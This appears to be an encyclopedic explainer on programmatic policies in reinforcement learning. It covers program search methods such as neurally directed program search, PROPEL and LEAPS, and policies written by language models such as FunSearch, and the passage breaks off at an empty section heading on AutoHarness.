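# Programmatic policies and code-writing agents as inspectable alternatives to neural policies

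## What a programmatic policy is and what can be inspected in it

A programmatic policy is a rule for choosing actions, written as source code or an equivalent form such as a decision tree. Programmatic policies are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by acting and collecting rewards. Most such systems use a neural policy, which stores the rule in the weights of a neural network. Programmatic policies interest people who build or audit agents because they can read the code before it runs, follow it line by line afterwards, and in some cases prove things about it. Since 2022, language models have written many of these programs, so the subject now includes robots and game players whose code no human wrote.

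### Agents, policies and weights

An agent is anything that acts, such as a robot, a simulated car, or a player in a game. The state is everything that is true of the agent's environment at a given moment, and the agent usually sees only part of it, called its observation. The agent takes an action and the state changes. The environment sometimes returns a reward, a number that the designers use to try to communicate what they want, as Verma (2021) explains in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action.

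Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, write a policy as a function π: O × H → A × H. It takes an observation (in O) and the policy's memory (an internal state in H), and returns an action (in A) and an updated memory. The best policy has the highest total reward per episode, averaged over the situations in which an episode might start. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the policy the whole history of observations and actions as input, and weight later rewards less. In both versions the next action can depend on the past, so a reader who knows only the current observation may be unable to predict it.

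A neural policy computes each action through a long chain of arithmetic on learned weights. Anyone who has the weights can compute the action for any observation, but they can't find the general rule by looking at the weights. In an ordinary network no weight stands for "wall ahead", and most weights contribute to the response to most observations, so the practical way to find out what the network does in a new situation is to run it there. Verma lists two consequences among the drawbacks of neural models: they are hard to audit and debug, and they lack the abstractions that would keep them small enough for automated reasoning tools to check.

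A neural policy can do well in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural policy on 8-by-8-cell mazes, where it earned the full return of 1.00. On 100-by-100-cell mazes, the same kind of policy averaged a return of 0.04 without further training.

### A two-line program, traced by hand

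That experiment took place in Karel, a grid world with a small robot in it, which began as a tool for teaching programming and which researchers have since adopted as a test bed. The robot has five actions: move forward one cell, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker, put down a marker. It has five perceptions, which cover whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right are clear and whether there are markers on its own cell. A Karel program combines these with "if", "while" and "repeat". This makes Karel a domain-specific language, a small programming language for one kind of task, and its narrowness is deliberate: the version that Carvalho and colleagues use has no variables and no subroutines. One of their example programs, without the language's bracket marks, has a single condition and a body of two actions:

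```
IF markersPresent:
    pickMarker
    move
```

Suppose the robot stands on a cell with one marker, and the cell ahead is free. The condition is true, so the robot picks up the marker. The next line is "move", so it steps forward, and the program ends.

Now suppose the same robot stands in the same place with no marker on its cell. The condition is false and both actions are inside the "if", so the program ends and the robot stays where it is. Someone who skimmed the code as "pick up any marker and carry on" would have expected the robot to step forward.

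The robot's observation and the point its program has reached together determine its next action, so a reader needs both to predict it. In the run that began with a marker, the robot perceives the same things just after the pick-up as it does in the run that began without one: nothing on its cell and free space ahead. But in one run the next action is a step, and in the other there is no next action, because the program has reached a different point. Carvalho and colleagues treat the pointer to this point in the program as the policy's internal state.

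The code also leaves open some things that a casual reader might think it settles. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes "pickMarker" as lifting a single marker, so if there are two on the cell, the robot takes one and moves on without the other. If there is a wall ahead, the program still issues "move", because it never checks "frontIsClear", and the simulator determines what happens to the robot.

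### Predicting, tracing and proving

People who say they can inspect a policy may mean that they can predict its next action, trace why it took a past one, or prove something about every action it could take. A policy can be easy to inspect in one of these senses and hard to inspect in another.

A reader can use a programmatic policy's code to predict its behaviour before running it. For example, Verma and colleagues obtained a program that controls the accelerator of a car in a racing simulator. The program receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two, the car's position relative to the centre line of the track and the engine speed. A reader can see that the other 27 have no influence on the accelerator, which is very hard to learn from a network's weights. Verma sums up a close variant in plain English: if the car is aligned with the axis of the track, accelerate, and otherwise slow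 down. The code is more exact. If the position reading is within 0.001 of zero, the target engine-speed reading is 0.44, and otherwise it is 0.40. Because this check uses position and not angle, a car that crosses the centre line at a steep angle also passes. The formula that follows contains the multipliers 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, and most readers will need a calculator to work out how far the pedal goes down.

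Tracing happens after a run, using a record of it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a program's execution trace gives a chain of reasoning for each action, which lets a person contest a bad one. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for the combat game StarCraft in which a Stalker, a unit that shoots from a distance, retreats when the nearest visible enemy Zealot, a melee fighter, comes within 2.8 map units. If the Stalker attacked fewer than four steps earlier, the threshold rises to 5.7. When a Stalker backs away from a Zealot at a distance of 4, the trace shows that it did so because it had recently attacked. An engineer can also log every intermediate value in a neural network, but that log contains no named condition to agree or disagree with.

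A proof covers all inputs, including those nobody has tried. The text of the Karel program is enough to prove that it never puts down a marker, because "putMarker" doesn't occur in it, and that it moves the robot only directly after a pick-up. The text also shows that the program can send the robot towards a wall, which happens when there is a marker underfoot and a wall in front. Proving claims about outcomes, such as "the robot will clear the room", also requires a description of the world. Proofs are possible for some neural policies too. Verma notes that researchers have verified properties of networks for airborne collision avoidance, though the techniques scale poorly.

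A policy can be short and easy to follow but still hard to predict, as another example from Zhang and colleagues shows. A coding agent had to make a simulated robot run, using 10,000 recorded steps of another controller operating it. The agent wrote a program that uses kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that compares the present observation with recorded ones and returns a weighted sum, with coefficients fitted to the data. The method takes little code and a programmer can follow every operation, but nobody could say what the robot's joints will do without running the program. It is a programmatic policy by definition, but its behavior is hardly easier to predict than a neural network's.

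Program size has a similar effect. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which presents a method for learning scheduling programs, caps their depth at four because people struggle to understand large programs, even though deeper ones can perform better. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) points out that a designer can also choose a language whose programs are easier to understand and verify. Much of a policy's readability is therefore settled before the search for the policy begins. *DiPRL* (2026), which presents a method for learning programmatic policies, identifies as an open question whether its programs improve interpretability at all. It seems best to expect a policy written as source code to be readable, but to check this case by case.

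### From hand-written controllers to generated programs

Engineers wrote policies by hand long before anyone used machine learning to produce them. The standard example is the PID controller, which sets an action from the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). The racing program above is two such controllers with a condition that switches between them. Liu and colleagues trace the idea of representing reinforcement-learning policies as programs to work by Andre and Russell in 2001, but the name and the formal problem of programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning date from 2018. Verma and colleagues defined the problem as finding the program that earns the most reward within a given policy language and sketch. A sketch is a partial grammar that gives the shape of the program and leaves holes in it. Verma and colleagues'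 method, neurally directed program search, uses a trained neural policy to guide the search. Carvalho and colleagues recount that most of the early programs had no memory. State machines and programs with loops followed in 2020 and 2021.

Language models can now write the code for policies. *Code as Policies* (2022), from Google's robotics group, used a model to turn commands in ordinary language into robot code that processes the output of object detectors and calls ready-made motion functions. Voyager (2023), a Minecraft agent, kept the code for its skills in a library. More recently, models have written whole policies that then run without the model. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a fairly small Google model, write Python players for 16 one-player text games. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-6 Astra,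 the simulator's source code and let it write policies for combat, navigation and control tasks.

### Four arrangements

Four arrangements from this history are now in use, and "the agent's policy is code" means something different in each. In the table, "generator" means the language model that writes the code. The last row is based on *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), in which a programming agent writes and tests robot tools, and a separate model with fixed weights then selects among them.

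| Arrangement | What a person can read | What remains a neural network | Does the generator run while the agent acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program found by search (Verma and colleagues) | The whole policy, before it runs | Nothing in the program itself; any learned perception that feeds it | No; in most cases there is no generator |
| A program that a language model wrote in advance (Lou and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues) | The whole policy, before it runs | The generator, which has finished its work; any learned perception or controller that the program relies on | No |
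| A language model that writes code during the task (*Code as Policies*) | Each program once it exists, but none of those still to come | The generator; object detectors and other learned perception | Yes, whenever the task calls for new code; not while a program executes |
| A library of stored code skills (*Make Code as Policy Great Again*) | Every stored skill, and a log of which ones ran | The model that selects skills and fills in their settings; learned perception | A model runs between skills to select the next; the writing of new skills may have stopped |

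The arrangements overlap. Liu and colleagues let a language model write first drafts of Karel programs and then improve them by search, which fits both of the top two rows. In both cases the finished program can be read in full, so the difference matters little to someone who only wants to read it. It matters more to someone who asks why the program has the form it has, since the code may not show what led a language model to write it that way.

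A policy is harder to inspect if it still depends on a language model when it runs than if it is a finished program. Lou and colleagues built both kinds. In one, the language model proposes each move in a game, and a generated program checks that the move is legal and requests another if it isn't. Reading that program shows which moves it will reject, but not which legal move the model will choose. In the other, the program picks the move itself, using only basic Python and standard numerical libraries. They remark that such code could in principle call a language model. Such a call takes only one line, so an auditor who receives a "code policy" has good reason to search it for calls to a model before reading anything else.

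Speed often determines which arrangement a builder can use. A language model responds too slowly to issue each command a walking humanoid needs, so in *HuGo* (2026) the model writes the robot's high-level policy as code that runs fast enough. That code sends commands to a separate low-level policy, and logic that looks reasonable when read may still fail because of tracking errors or the physics of contact. A builder with a skill library can choose how much the robot does between the model's decisions. One pick-and-place call in *Make Code as Policy Great Again* covers approach, grasp, transfer, placement and retreat without querying the model in between. Larger skills let a person read off a longer stretch of behaviour in advance.

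Perception appears in every row of the table, but it is easy to overlook in the Karel example because the simulator always reports correctly whether a marker is present. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to satisfy on real robots, and suggest using object-detection networks to meet it. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built around code, likewise does not count raw perception or a model's internal reasoning as code, even where code handles their results. On a robot with a camera, the two-line program would be as readable as before, but whether "markersPresent" comes out true on a dusty floor in bad light would depend on the weights of a neural network.

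## Searching a restricted language for a policy

Before language models could write policies, researchers found programs by search. They fixed a small language, ran candidate programs in a simulator and kept the one that did best. Verma and colleagues state the task in one line:

e* = arg max R(e), over all programs e in [S]

Here S is the sketch, [S] is the set of programs that fit it, and R(e) is program e's average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The solution e* is the program in [S] with the highest R.

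This is the ordinary goal of reinforcement learning, except that the policy must come from [S], which rules out the usual training method, gradient descent (or ascent, for a reward). That method relies on a network's weights being continuous numbers. It estimates how the reward would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts all the weights to increase it. A program's structure can't be adjusted this way because there is nothing halfway between "move" and "turn left", or between having a loop and not having one. Changing one word can make a program that finishes the course fail to start. The constants in a program are continuous, but a threshold in a condition is often no easier to adjust, because shifting it has no effect until some reading falls on the other side, and then the action changes abruptly.

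Trying every program is impractical too, so a workable search has to skip most of them. Karel has only five actions, but there are 9,765,625 ways to write ten of them in a row, even without loops or conditions. If the candidate programs contain unknown constants, each candidate needs its own round of training, and a single round may take millions of simulator steps (Qiu and Zhu, 2022, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*).

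### A grammar for driving

Verma and colleagues tested their method mainly in TORCS, an open-source car-racing simulator, where a policy had to set the accelerator and steering using 29 sensors. They based their sketch on PID controllers, which they expected to drive a car well, but they didn't know the right settings or when the car should switch from one controller to another.

The error in a PID controller is the gap between a target and a sensor reading. If the target for engine speed is 0.44 and the sensor reads 0.40, the error is 0.04. The controller adds three terms, each with its own constant multiplier. The proportional term uses the present error, so it pushes harder the further the reading is from the target. The integral term uses the sum of recent errors, so it builds up when an error persists. The derivative term uses the latest change in the error to resist fast changes, which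 helps keep the reading from overshooting.

In slightly simplified notation, the grammar is:

```
P ::= peek(target - h, -1)
I ::= fold(+, target - h)
D ::= peek(h, -2) - peek(h, -1)
C ::= c1*P + c2*I + c3*D
B ::= c0 + c1*peek(h1, -1) + ... + cm*peek(hm, -1) > 0
      |  B or B  |  B and B
E ::= C  |  if B then E else E
```

Each rule lists the forms that an expression may take, with a vertical bar between alternatives. The list h holds one sensor's readings so far. The latest reading is peek(h, -1), and peek(h, -2) is the one before it. The fold operation adds up a list, and in the racing experiments it covers the last five readings. D subtracts the latest reading from the one before it because the error falls when the reading rises.

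A complete program, E, is either a single controller or an "if" that selects between two smaller programs, which may contain further "if"s. The experiments allowed up to five nested "if"s. Each c is a number to be filled in. The grammar permits a great many programs, but it cannot express a controller that multiplies two sensor readings or remembers the previous lap.

### Neurally directed program search

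The search begins by training a neural policy, even though the aim is to end up without one. Verma and colleagues train a network to drive with a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and this network serves as the oracle. They can then score a program by how closely its actions match the oracle's:

d(e) = Σ ‖e(h) − oracle(h)‖, summed over all histories h in H

H is a collection of driving situations, each with the sensor readings that led up to it. This distance is easier to work with than reward because it gives a separate comparison for every moment of the drive. Reward accumulates over a whole lap, so if the car crashes near the end, it's hard to tell which part of the program was at fault.

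The search then goes as follows.

1. The oracle drives one lap, and the search stores the sensor readings at each step in H.
2. The search builds a pool of programs that imitate the oracle on these histories, runs each of them in the simulator, and starts from the one with the highest reward. The final result depends heavily on this starting point.
3. The current program drives a lap of its own. The search adds the readings from this lap to H, together with the action that the oracle would have taken at each of them.
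4. The search lists templates, which are programs with unknowns in place of the constants. It gets them by cutting pieces out of the current program and regrowing them by the rules of the sketch, and it tries shorter templates first.
5. Bayesian optimization looks for the constants that give each template the smallest distance d. This technique uses the values tried so far to build a statistical model of how d depends on the constants, and the model suggests which values to try next.
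6. The program with the smallest d drives for reward. If it earns more than its predecessor, the search goes back to step 3. Otherwise it stops and returns the predecessor.

Step 3 is needed because a clumsy early program steers the car into situations the oracle never gets into, such as heading straight for a wall. The oracle's lap contains no example of recovering from that, so a search that used only that lap couldn't tell a program that recovers from one that doesn't. Verma and colleagues adapted the idea from DAgger, a 2011 imitation-learning algorithm. DAgger's goal is to match the expert, but here matching only picks the next candidate, and the reward in step 6 determines whether the search continues.

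The way the search fits a program's constants can greatly affect its score. Verma and colleagues also tried MountainCar, a task with only three possible actions in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With Bayesian optimization, their program scored −143.86, well below the −110 at which the task counts as solved. They then used a constraint solver, a tool that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, to find constants that reproduced the oracle's actions as far as possible. That program scored −108.06. The solver didn't scale to continuous actions, so they used Bayesian optimization for all the racing experiments.

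### The acceleration program, term by term

On a track called Aalborg, the search returned this program for the accelerator:

```
if   0.001 - peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0  and
     0.001 + peek(TrackPos, -1) > 0
then 3.97  * peek(0.44 - RPM, -1)
   + 0.01  * fold(+, 0.44 - RPM)
   + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
else 3.97  * peek(0.40 - RPM, -1)
   + 0.01  * fold(+, 0.40 - RPM)
   + 48.79 * (peek(RPM, -2) - peek(RPM, -1))
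```

Its only two sensors are TrackPos, the car's position relative to the centre line, and RPM, the engine speed on the simulator's own scale. Together, the two comparisons test whether the car is within 0.001 of the centre line.

Both branches are PID controllers for engine speed, with a proportional constant of 3.97, an integral constant of 0.01 and a derivative constant of 48.79. They differ only in the target, which is 0.44 on the centre line and 0.40 elsewhere. Despite the length of the code, the condition therefore only adds a fixed amount of accelerator. For the same engine readings, the "then" branch always outputs 0.161 more than the "else" branch (3.97 × 0.04, plus 0.01 × 5 × 0.04).

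Suppose the car is on the centre line and the engine has held steady at 0.40 for five readings. The proportional term is 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159, the integral term is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 and the derivative term is zero, for a total of 0.161. Now suppose the engine was at 0.39 until the last reading, when it rose to 0.40. The proportional term is unchanged, but the derivative term is 48.79 × (−0.01) = −0.488. The total is about −0.33, so the command is negative even though the engine is still below its target. A summary like "accelerate when the car is centred" leaves out the derivative term, which is the largest one whenever engine speed changes quickly.

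The integral term has almost no effect in this program, because a steady error acts about 80 times more strongly through the proportional term. On an easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the search found a program of the same form with the constants 0.95, 5.02 and 43.89. There, a steady error acts mainly through the integral term (5 × 5.02 = 25.1, against 0.95). A reader has to do this arithmetic to notice that the two programs control the engine differently.

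The steering program for Aalborg is shorter. It is a single PID controller with no condition, a TrackPos target of zero, and the constants 0.97, 0.05 and 49.98.

### Taking the method apart

Verma and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time and gave each version twelve hours to find a program that could complete a race. The table gives the programs' average lap times in minutes and seconds. "None" means the search found no program that could finish.

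| Version of the search | CG-Speedway-1 (easier) | Aalborg (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No "if" in the sketch | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No oracle | 2:07.09 | None |
| No states from the program's own laps | None | None |
| No sketch | None | None |

Without the sketch, the search had to explore the whole policy language, where programs that can drive are extremely rare. When it lacked the states from the program's own laps, it had no guidance once the car left the oracle's path. No program completed a lap on either track in either case. The version without an oracle produced a program that finished on the easier track, though it took about twice as long per lap, so the human knowledge in the sketch seems to have mattered more there than the trained network.

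The "if" contributed little, saving 0.04 seconds a lap on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg. The method is supposed to choose the program with fewer "if"s when two programs have lap times within a second of each other, so it's odd that the accelerator program for the easier track still has one. The search may never have tried an unconditional program with equally good constants.

### Improving the guide along with the program

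A program that imitates a neural network tends to perform worse than the network, because the network may drive in ways that no short program can copy. Researchers call this loss of performance the distillation gap. The program also inherits the network's failures. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, repeated neurally directed program search with 25 random seeds on each of five tracks. On Alpine-2, the hardest track, 92% of the runs ended in a crash, the same rate as for the neural policies that the programs imitated.

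Their own method, PROPEL, changes the oracle as it goes. It works with a mixed policy:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s)

In this formula s is the current state, π is a program, f is a neural network and λ is a small number that limits the network's influence. Each round begins with an update, in which ordinary gradient training adjusts the network while the program stays fixed, so that the mixture should drive better than the program alone. A projection then searches for a new program π that imitates the mixture, again adding the states that the program reaches. The next round starts a fresh network around the new program. PROPEL never needs the gradient of a program, and each search only has to imitate a modest correction to the existing program.

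The 2019 paper includes a bound on how far the programs π₁ to π_T from T rounds fall short, on average, of the best program π* in the language:

E[(1/T) Σ J(π_t)] − J(π*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β)

J is the expected cost of a policy, σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β is their systematic error and ε is the error from imperfect imitation. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term. The errors from ε and β remain, but they don't accumulate from one round to the next. The proof assumes that J is convex, which roughly means that the cost surface is a single bowl with no smaller dips to get stuck in. This is a strong assumption for driving a car, so the bound is evidence that the scheme is sensible, but not a guarantee for any particular track.

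On Alpine-2, PROPEL's crash rate was 16%. Its starting point, a slow, simple PID controller that crashed in none of the runs, helped keep that rate low. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it also failed on several tracks. The rounds of training still cut the starting controller's median lap on one track from 313 seconds to 94.

One of PROPEL's accelerator programs is nearly identical to the one printed above. It has the same condition with a wider band (±0.011), targets of 0.45 and 0.39, and the constants 3.54, 0.03 and 53.39. The language offers little besides PID controllers and thresholds, so we should expect similar programs whether or not both searches found the right way to drive.

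### Programs that remember what they are doing

Better guidance doesn't help if the language can't express the behaviour. The racing programs use a few recent readings and have no other memory, so the same readings always produce the same action. Such a program couldn't control a robot that carries boxes back and forth along a corridor with sensors that read the same in both directions, because halfway along, the robot needs some record of which way it is going.

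*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) represents learned policies as state machines. A state machine has a fixed set of modes, each with a simple rule for acting, and conditions for switching between them. In the corridor, one mode would drive right until a wall is near, and the machine would then switch to a mode that drives left. The machine can repeat this cycle any number of times, so a policy learned from a few repetitions can also handle many more. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization.

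State machines are hard to learn because they combine a discrete structure (the modes and the switches between them) with continuous constants inside the rules. The 2020 method, called adaptive teaching, also relies on imitation, but the teacher keeps adjusting to the structure of the state machine that is learning from it. Like PROPEL, it addresses the problem of a teacher whose behaviour the student cannot copy. Trivedi and colleagues object that state machines scale badly. Since every mode may need a switch to every other mode, complexity can grow with the square of the number of modes.

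### Giving the program a gradient

Qiu and Zhu do without an oracle by changing the language until gradients exist. An ordinary "if B > 0 then C else E" jumps from one action to another as B passes zero. They replace it with a blend:

action = σ(B) · C + (1 − σ(B)) · E

Here σ is the sigmoid function (unrelated to the σ in PROPEL's bound), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when B is zero. If B is 2, σ(B) is about 0.88, so the action is 88% C and 12% E. A small change in any constant now makes a small change in the action, so gradient methods work.

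The method treats the structure of the program in the same way. Wherever the grammar offers a choice, such as between a plain controller and another "if", the method keeps all the options and gives each a trainable weight. The weights at each choice add up to one. This produces one large policy that mixes every program up to a depth limit, which was six in the main experiments. Training alternates between the constants and the weights. At the end, the method keeps the option with the largest weight at every choice, discards the rest and trains the constants of the remaining program once more. The worst-case number of operations needed to run the mixture grows exponentially with the depth.

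On three of the four tasks in the main comparison, searching for a program's structure and then retraining the program took fewer simulator steps in total than training a program from scratch with the right structure already in place. On the fourth task, a maze for a four-legged robot, search and retraining took 8 million steps, compared with 4 million for training from scratch.

Qiu and Zhu measured success by dividing the final distance to the goal by the starting distance, so lower is better. In the maze, their programs averaged 0.10, against 0.33 for programs that learned by imitating a neural oracle. On a task where a running robot had to jump hurdles, the figures were 0.03 and 0.67. These programs call ready-made skills such as walking up or jumping, each of which is a neural network trained beforehand, rather than controlling the robot's joints themselves. When the programs had to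 compute joint commands directly from the sensor readings, the maze figure was 0.87, meaning the robot made hardly any progress toward the goal.

The maze program is also harder to read than it looks. One of its three branches is easy to follow and amounts to "95% walk up, 5% walk left". But more than one branch can be active at once, so a reader who treats the "if" as an ordinary "if" will misread the program. Each condition is a weighted sum of six quantities, and the underlying skills are neural networks, as opaque as any other.

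### Searching a learned space, or the text itself

Carvalho and colleagues note that more expressive languages, such as Karel, which has loops and keeps track of the program's current position, are often too discontinuous for gradient methods. Searching them by trial and error can also go wrong. Trivedi and colleagues trained a network to write Karel programs one word at a time, with reward as its only feedback. On complex programs, it rarely produced loops or conditions and instead wrote long lists of actions, probably because actions brought reward sooner.

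LEAPS therefore starts by learning a smoother space to search in. An encoder network turns the text of a program into a list of numbers, which is a point in the space, and a decoder network turns the point back into a program. The training set is 35,000 random Karel programs unrelated to any particular task. Training penalises the system when the decoded text differs from the original, when the decoded program acts differently, and when a further network, given the point and the current state of the grid, can't predict the program's actions. The last two penalties are there because different texts can do the same thing, so "move, move" and "repeat twice: move" should end up close together.

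To solve a task, LEAPS samples a batch of points, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and shifts its sampling towards the points whose programs earned the most reward. Then it repeats the process. This search, called the cross-entropy method, needs no gradient. The finished policy is ordinary Karel code with no network in it.

LEAPS works well only when the random training programs resemble a program that solves the task. On the Harvester task, where the robot has to pick up a marker from every cell of the grid, LEAPS averaged a return of 0.45 out of 1.00. The solution Trivedi and colleagues wrote by hand was longer and more complex than most of the training programs.

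Carvalho and colleagues tested whether the learned space helps by running hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, directly on program text. The search starts from a random program and makes 250 variants of it, each by replacing a random piece with a new one generated from the grammar. For example, if the Karel program picks up a marker and steps forward, a variant might replace "move" with "while frontIsClear: move", which would send the robot on to the next wall. If a variant earns more reward, the search continues from it; otherwise, it restarts from a new random program. Each run was limited to one million program evaluations.

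Hill climbing matched or beat both LEAPS and a later extension of it on all ten Karel tasks. The gap was clearest on the harder tasks. In DoorKey, the robot has to pick up a marker, which opens a second room, and then reach a goal in that room. Each stage earns half of the reward. Every search in the learned space scored 0.50, while hill climbing averaged 0.84. In Snake, LEAPS averaged 0.23, the extension 0.33 and hill climbing 0.65.

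The learned space contains programs that score above 0.50 on DoorKey, but the searches in it failed to find them. To see why, Carvalho and colleagues ran hill climbing in both spaces from 10,000 starting points per task. It got stuck on poor programs more often in the learned space on most tasks, and no less often on the rest. Yet neighbouring programs were about equally similar in behaviour in the two spaces. LEAPS trains for similar behaviour among neighbours, but this apparently isn't enough to make a space easy to search.

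Some of LEAPS's deficit came from its search method rather than its space. With a different search in a learned space of the same kind, the score on the Seeder task rose from 0.51 to 1.00, matching hill climbing. The comparison also covers only one small language, with programs of at most 45 symbols and a fast simulator. A million trial runs would be impractical on a physical robot. Still, the result is a problem for anyone proposing a learned space, since hill climbing needs no training and nobody had used it as a baseline.

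### When a short optimal program exists

All of these searches assume that the language contains a good program of manageable size. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2025) prove this for one family of deterministic environments in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning: Navigating Gridworlds*. Each environment is a square divided into polygonal regions. In each region, the agent can travel in some of the four compass directions and in any diagonal between two permitted directions. It starts at a fixed point and must reach a target region in as few moves as possible, where a move is a straight line within one region.

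In the simplest language for this task, a policy would assign one direction to each region. That is enough for a map on which the path spirals inwards to the target. But the paper also gives a map where such a policy fails, because the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, going right the first time and left the second.

Their language gets around this with subgoals. A program is a series of blocks of the form "do these instructions until you reach this edge", and when the agent reaches that edge, the next block begins. For each edge the agent might be on, the instructions in a block specify which stretch of another edge to head for, which end of that stretch to prefer, and alternatives in case it is out of reach. Shabadi and colleagues took the idea of subgoals from a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950, whose relays stored only the points in a maze at which to change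 direction. The spiral needs a single block with instructions for four edges. The agent circles these edges until the target comes within reach, so the same few lines would work for a spiral with more turns.

They prove that whenever a path to the target exists, this language contains an optimal program of size at most on the order of n⁴ for a map with n regions. Such a map has at most n² edges, and the program needs at most one block for each new edge that the path visits. By the m-th block, the path has visited m edges. A shortest path never crosses itself, which limits how it can return to an edge, so twelve targets per edge are always enough. The m-th block therefore has at most 12m instructions, and summing these for m from 1 to n² gives the n⁴ bound.

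This sum is 3,900 instructions for the five regions of the spiral, though the actual program fits on eleven lines. The theorem rules out explosive growth but doesn't guarantee that a person could read the program. It also counts each coordinate as one unit of space, however many digits it has. A reader would probably prefer a much smaller program that needs only slightly more moves, but the paper leaves open whether one exists.

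The result also does not directly apply to learning, because the algorithm that builds the program has the complete map and works backwards from the target, whereas a reinforcement learning agent would have to discover the map by trial and error. Three dimensions are also much harder than two, since no algorithm can decide for every three-dimensional map whether a path exists.

### What the choice of language settles

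Shabadi and colleagues describe the design of a language as a compromise between making it rich enough to express a good policy and simple enough for people to read and for an algorithm to learn. Trivedi and colleagues' results on StairClimber, a Karel task in which the robot repeats a four-step climbing pattern until it reaches a marker, show the value of a richer language. A decision tree, which can't loop, scored 0.02, while the programs from LEAPS, which can, scored 1.00. But a language can also be too large for the search. In the racing experiments above, the search found no program in the larger language that could finish a lap, even though that language contained every program that the sketch did.

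The primitives matter as much as the grammar. Qiu and Zhu's programs could solve the maze once the language included "walk up" and "walk left", but the robot's legs are controlled entirely by networks behind those primitives, which the program doesn't show. The racing sketch has no such hidden parts, and every program that fits it describes the car's behaviour in terms of targets, errors and thresholds on sensor readings. Writing that sketch required knowing that PID controllers suit cars, and a new kind of task would need a new sketch from someone who knows that task equally well.

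## Having a language model write the whole policy before it runs

Language models train on a great deal of code, including controllers and game players, so they can write a policy without a sketch from an expert. The first attempt often fails, and researchers therefore put the model in a loop:

1. A person describes the task and writes the opening line of a Python function, which fixes what the policy receives and what it must return. In a board game, it might receive the board as text and return a move.
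2. The generator writes the rest of the function.
3. An evaluation program runs the function in the environment and records its score and any errors.
4. The generator receives earlier code together with the scores or errors, and writes a new version.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the score is high enough or the budget runs out. The generator's weights don't change, so any improvement comes from the stored programs and the feedback on them. The best program then runs without the generator.

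### FunSearch

The evolutionary form of this loop comes from FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 to look for new results in mathematics. One of their targets was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. The model wrote a function that gives every point a priority, rather than listing points itself. A fixed procedure then went through the points in order of priority and kept each one that didn't complete a line.

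Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, use the same scheme for robot control. A database stores programs with their scores. Each prompt contains two high-scoring programs, labelled as successive versions, and the language model writes the next version. It may combine the two or alter one, much like crossover and mutation in a genetic algorithm, or write something new. Several groups of programs, called islands, evolve separately so that one early high-scoring program can't dominate the whole search.

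FunSearch's generator, Google's Codey model, needed repeated attempts to write a winning priority function. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) describes the method as enumerative search, which generates candidates and tests each one. But the choice of generator mattered. The FunSearch team could not find the same admissible sets (building blocks for large cap sets) with a constraint solver, random mutations or a different language model.

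According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reading the programs also helped the team discover symmetries in the problem, and they then restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries. This is good evidence that the programs were readable, though the readers were experts who had built the system.

A priority function isn't a policy, because it doesn't act on an environment. But if the function returns an action instead of a priority, and a simulator provides the score, the same loop searches for policies.

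### Python instead of a small language

The racing sketch could not multiply two sensor readings, and Karel has no variables. Python removes both limits and adds ready-made libraries. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) obtained car-racing policies that process raw images with OpenCV, a standard image library, so perception is also written as code. Their starting program finds the road by looking for grey pixels with values between 95 and 115, which works because the simulator always draws the road in nearly the same grey. Python also saves experts the work of adapting a small language to each task. Hu and colleagues left older program-search methods out of their comparison because that adaptation would have taken too much work.

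The restrictions of a small language also had benefits, which are lost with Python. A program that fits the racing grammar always runs, while generated Python may crash or never finish, and it can be any length unless the researchers set a limit. Python programs can also delete files or open network connections. Lou and colleagues use a prompt that asks for only code that is safe to execute, but a prompt can't enforce this, so a careful builder would also run the code in a sandbox. Proving that a program behaves correctly is harder too. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general procedure can verify arbitrary programs in a language as powerful as Python, although people can still prove things about particular programs.

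Using a language model also makes it harder to know which policies the search could have found. Anyone can tell from the racing grammar that every result will be built from PID controllers and thresholds. Hu and colleagues note that when a language model proposes the programs, its abilities and knowledge implicitly limit the search. Those limits are in the model's weights, so nobody can read them the way they can read a grammar.

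### AutoHarness and illegal moves

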